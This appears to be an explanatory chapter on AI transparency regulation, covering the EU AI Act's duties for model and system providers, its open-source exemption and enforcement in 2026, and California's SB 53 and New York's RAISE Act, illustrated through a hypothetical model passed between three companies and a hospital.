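Terms of service can stop a hospital from testing an AI service, and voluntary agreements give access only to evaluators that a company has chosen. But legislators can require companies to disclose information. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind. It gives some duties to the company that makes a model and others to the company that builds a product on it.

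### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. An AI system is a product such as a chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

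A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's weights by its training tokens and then by six. If Heron has 30 billion weights and Northfield trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴

so Heron is well above the threshold.

The provider of a model is normally the company that develops it and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. It makes no difference whether people download the model, call it through an API or use it inside a chatbot. Northfield would therefore have the same basic duties for Heron if it never published the weights, apart from an exemption for open releases. It must:

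- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that want to build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. Filters on a hosted service therefore don't change how the Commission classifies the model behind them.

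The duties for systems are mostly in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, which is why Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, though the Commission encourages their providers to add marking voluntarily. A company that puts its own model in its own chatbot has the duties for both models and systems.

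Article 50 requires much less disclosure than the hospital needs. A provider can comply without disclosing which model its chatbot uses, or the version, system prompt or numerical precision.

### Who sees the documentation

Much of what a model's provider must document never reaches the public. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the technical documentation includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and release date, and that authorities receive it on request. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains a Model Documentation Form that collects these requirements and marks who should receive each item.

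| Information in the form | Companies building on the model | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size, inputs, outputs and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted uses and instructions for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, and how the developer obtained and chose it | No | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for main design choices | No | Yes |
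| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must give a legal basis and a purpose when it asks for the form, and may ask only for the items it needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require them to publish it.

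Northfield could therefore fill in every line, and the hospital might see none of it. As a customer of somebody else's chat product, the hospital could not ask for the items in the middle column. It could ask for them if it built its own summarising tool on Heron, because it would then probably count as a company building on the model.

The training summary is the main public document. Under the Commission's template, a developer lists the large public datasets it used, states whether it trained on its users' data, and names the websites that supplied the most scraped text. A large company lists the top 10% of domain names by volume. A newspaper could use the summary to find out whether its website was a major source, but the summary is not detailed enough to show whether the data included a particular document, such as a patient's letter.

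### The exemption for open models

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission explains that these two duties remain because releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

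The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It assumes that an open release is already transparent, but transparency alone does not make a dangerous model safe. The Act's preamble adds that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, just as other providers of such models must.

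The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the 2025 guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions that don't unfairly single out particular users. BLOOM's ban on medical advice might therefore be allowed, although it would not meet the Open Source AI Definition. Unlike that definition, the Commission doesn't require training code or a full description of the data.

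Kimi K3's licence would almost certainly fail this condition, because large inference companies need a separate agreement. GLM-5.3's licence is a less clear case. Zhipu could describe its security review as a safety measure, but only companies above a revenue threshold have to pass it, so the review doesn't seem to depend on risk. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the plain MIT licence, which should meet the condition.

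The exemption also requires that access be free. A developer loses it by charging for commercial use, by making people buy support to get the model, or by offering the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded website. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access normally counts as payment too. Developers can still sell optional services, so Northfield could charge for its hosted Heron and keep the exemption, as long as anyone could still download the weights for free.

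Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. A model card with no section on limitations, such as GLM-5.3's, might not be enough.

Systems released under open-source licences, including chatbots, remain fully subject to Article 50, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*.

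### The law and its enforcement in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The new law, often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. It left the duties of model providers and the open-source exemption in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, found that the law rolled back nothing already in force. Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output.

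The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Here the legislators did distinguish between releases and services. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests that a provider that keeps control of its system, such as by offering it through a website, could follow up reports of misuse. It adds that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributes the system, and gives open-source release as an example. The preamble also says the ban on abuse material should not prevent safety testing that national law already permits. Testers in countries whose law does not permit it could still face prosecution.

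The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

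The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received the requests. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December.

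On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work well against a hosted service but could not remove copies of a released model that people had already downloaded.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

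The AI Office supervises models across the EU, but it supervises systems only in certain cases, mainly when the same corporate group provides both the system and the model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The Office would therefore handle a complaint about Northfield's own chatbot, while a national authority would handle one about Quayside's. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would act as their single contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

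### One model and three companies

Suppose Northfield releases Heron's weights under Apache 2.0. A second company, Alderley, fine-tunes them on a billion tokens of medical letters and publishes the result. Quayside then hosts Alderley's version in a chat product, and the hospital's staff use it to summarise letters.

Alderley becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes Heron significantly. The Commission's rule of thumb is whether the extra training took more than a third of the original computing power. A third of Heron's total is 6 × 10²³ operations. Alderley used

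6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁰

so it would have needed more than 3,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. It therefore probably has no duties as a model provider.

| Disclosure under the AI Act | Northfield | Alderley | Quayside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | No | No |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt, but must publish how to use the model | No | No |
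| Copyright policy | Yes | No | No |
| Public summary of training content | Yes, for Heron | No | No |
| Notice that users are dealing with AI | No | No | Yes |
| Marks on generated content | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yes |

The public summary describes what Northfield trained on, but nobody has to publish anything about Alderley's letters. Of all the training data, the letters are the most likely to affect the hospital's summaries, and they may raise the most serious privacy questions.

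These rules don't require anyone to describe the served system either. Quayside must tell the hospital's staff that they are using AI, but it doesn't have to tell them that it runs Alderley's version of Heron, has quantized the weights or has added a system prompt. A patient who later reads a summary gets no notice from the chatbot because they aren't using it. Data protection law may entitle the patient to some of this information, and the hospital can demand whatever else it needs in its contract with Quayside. If Quayside's product counted as a medical device that needs outside approval, the high-risk rules would require more, but not until August 2028.

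The computing threshold also misses small changes with large effects, such as training away a model's safeguards. The Commission says the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, so it could still treat someone who removed safeguards this way as a provider. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. If Alderley met the threshold, it would have to document only its own changes and summarise only its own data.

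Northfield could shift its duties to others by clearly excluding the EU when it released Heron elsewhere. A company that then built Heron into a product for the EU would become the model's provider. If that company were Quayside, it would have to summarise training data it had never seen.

### California and New York

Two American states regulate only the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, over 50 times Heron's total. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

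| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| When to publish a report on a model | On making a new or substantially modified model available | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally 72 hours |
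| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 treats releasing a model's weights the same way as opening a service. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Before or when it does so, it must publish a report with the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so some duties apply even to models that outsiders can't use.

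In practice, the law works differently for released weights and hosted services. The 15 days for reporting an incident start only when the developer discovers it, and a developer that has released weights may never learn of it. For a service, the law requires a new report when the developer substantially modifies the model. A new system prompt or a stricter filter probably doesn't count, although either can change the service's answers considerably.

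A company that only hosts or lightly fine-tunes another developer's model is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it hasn't used enough computing power itself. Quayside would have no duties under the law even if Heron were large enough to be covered.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned from experts before SB 53 passed, recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protection and safe harbours for outside evaluators. SB 53 includes the first two but no safe harbour, so a researcher who tests a service in California still depends on the operator's terms.

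Congress also had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Arguments over lighter duties for open releases

Supporters of the EU exemption argue that open models help research and the economy, and that paperwork would discourage small developers from releasing them. A university that releases a model for free, for example, has no income from it to pay for lawyers. Supporters also point out that people who have the weights can test a model without relying on its maker's description.

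Critics can reply that weights reveal only some of the information that the exemption lets developers withhold. Anyone who downloads Heron can see its architecture and count its weights, but can't work out how Northfield chose the data, which training methods it tried or how much energy it used. The documentation form reserves most of these items for authorities, so regulators lose more from the exemption than the public does. Companies like Alderley also lose their entitlement to know the types and sources of the training data.

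The evidence suggests that developers don't reliably volunteer the missing information. Three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, scored poorly for transparency in 2025. Even AI21 Labs, which scored well, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. Olmo 3's developers chose to publish nearly everything, but the exemption would apply equally to a release that disclosed far less.

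It is less clear that legal duties would fill the gap. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than those that hadn't, and that most of the difference came from matters such as usage policies, not training data. The researchers collected the scores before the AI Office could issue fines, so the effect may be larger in later years.

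The exemption is easiest to defend for the duty to appoint a representative, which costs a small developer money and gives users no information. It is harder to defend for the information owed to companies building on a model. Northfield could write this information up once and publish it with the weights, and it already has to publish part of it to qualify for the exemption. Requiring the types and sources of training data as well would add a few pages to Heron's model card, and Alderley, Quayside and the hospital could all read them.
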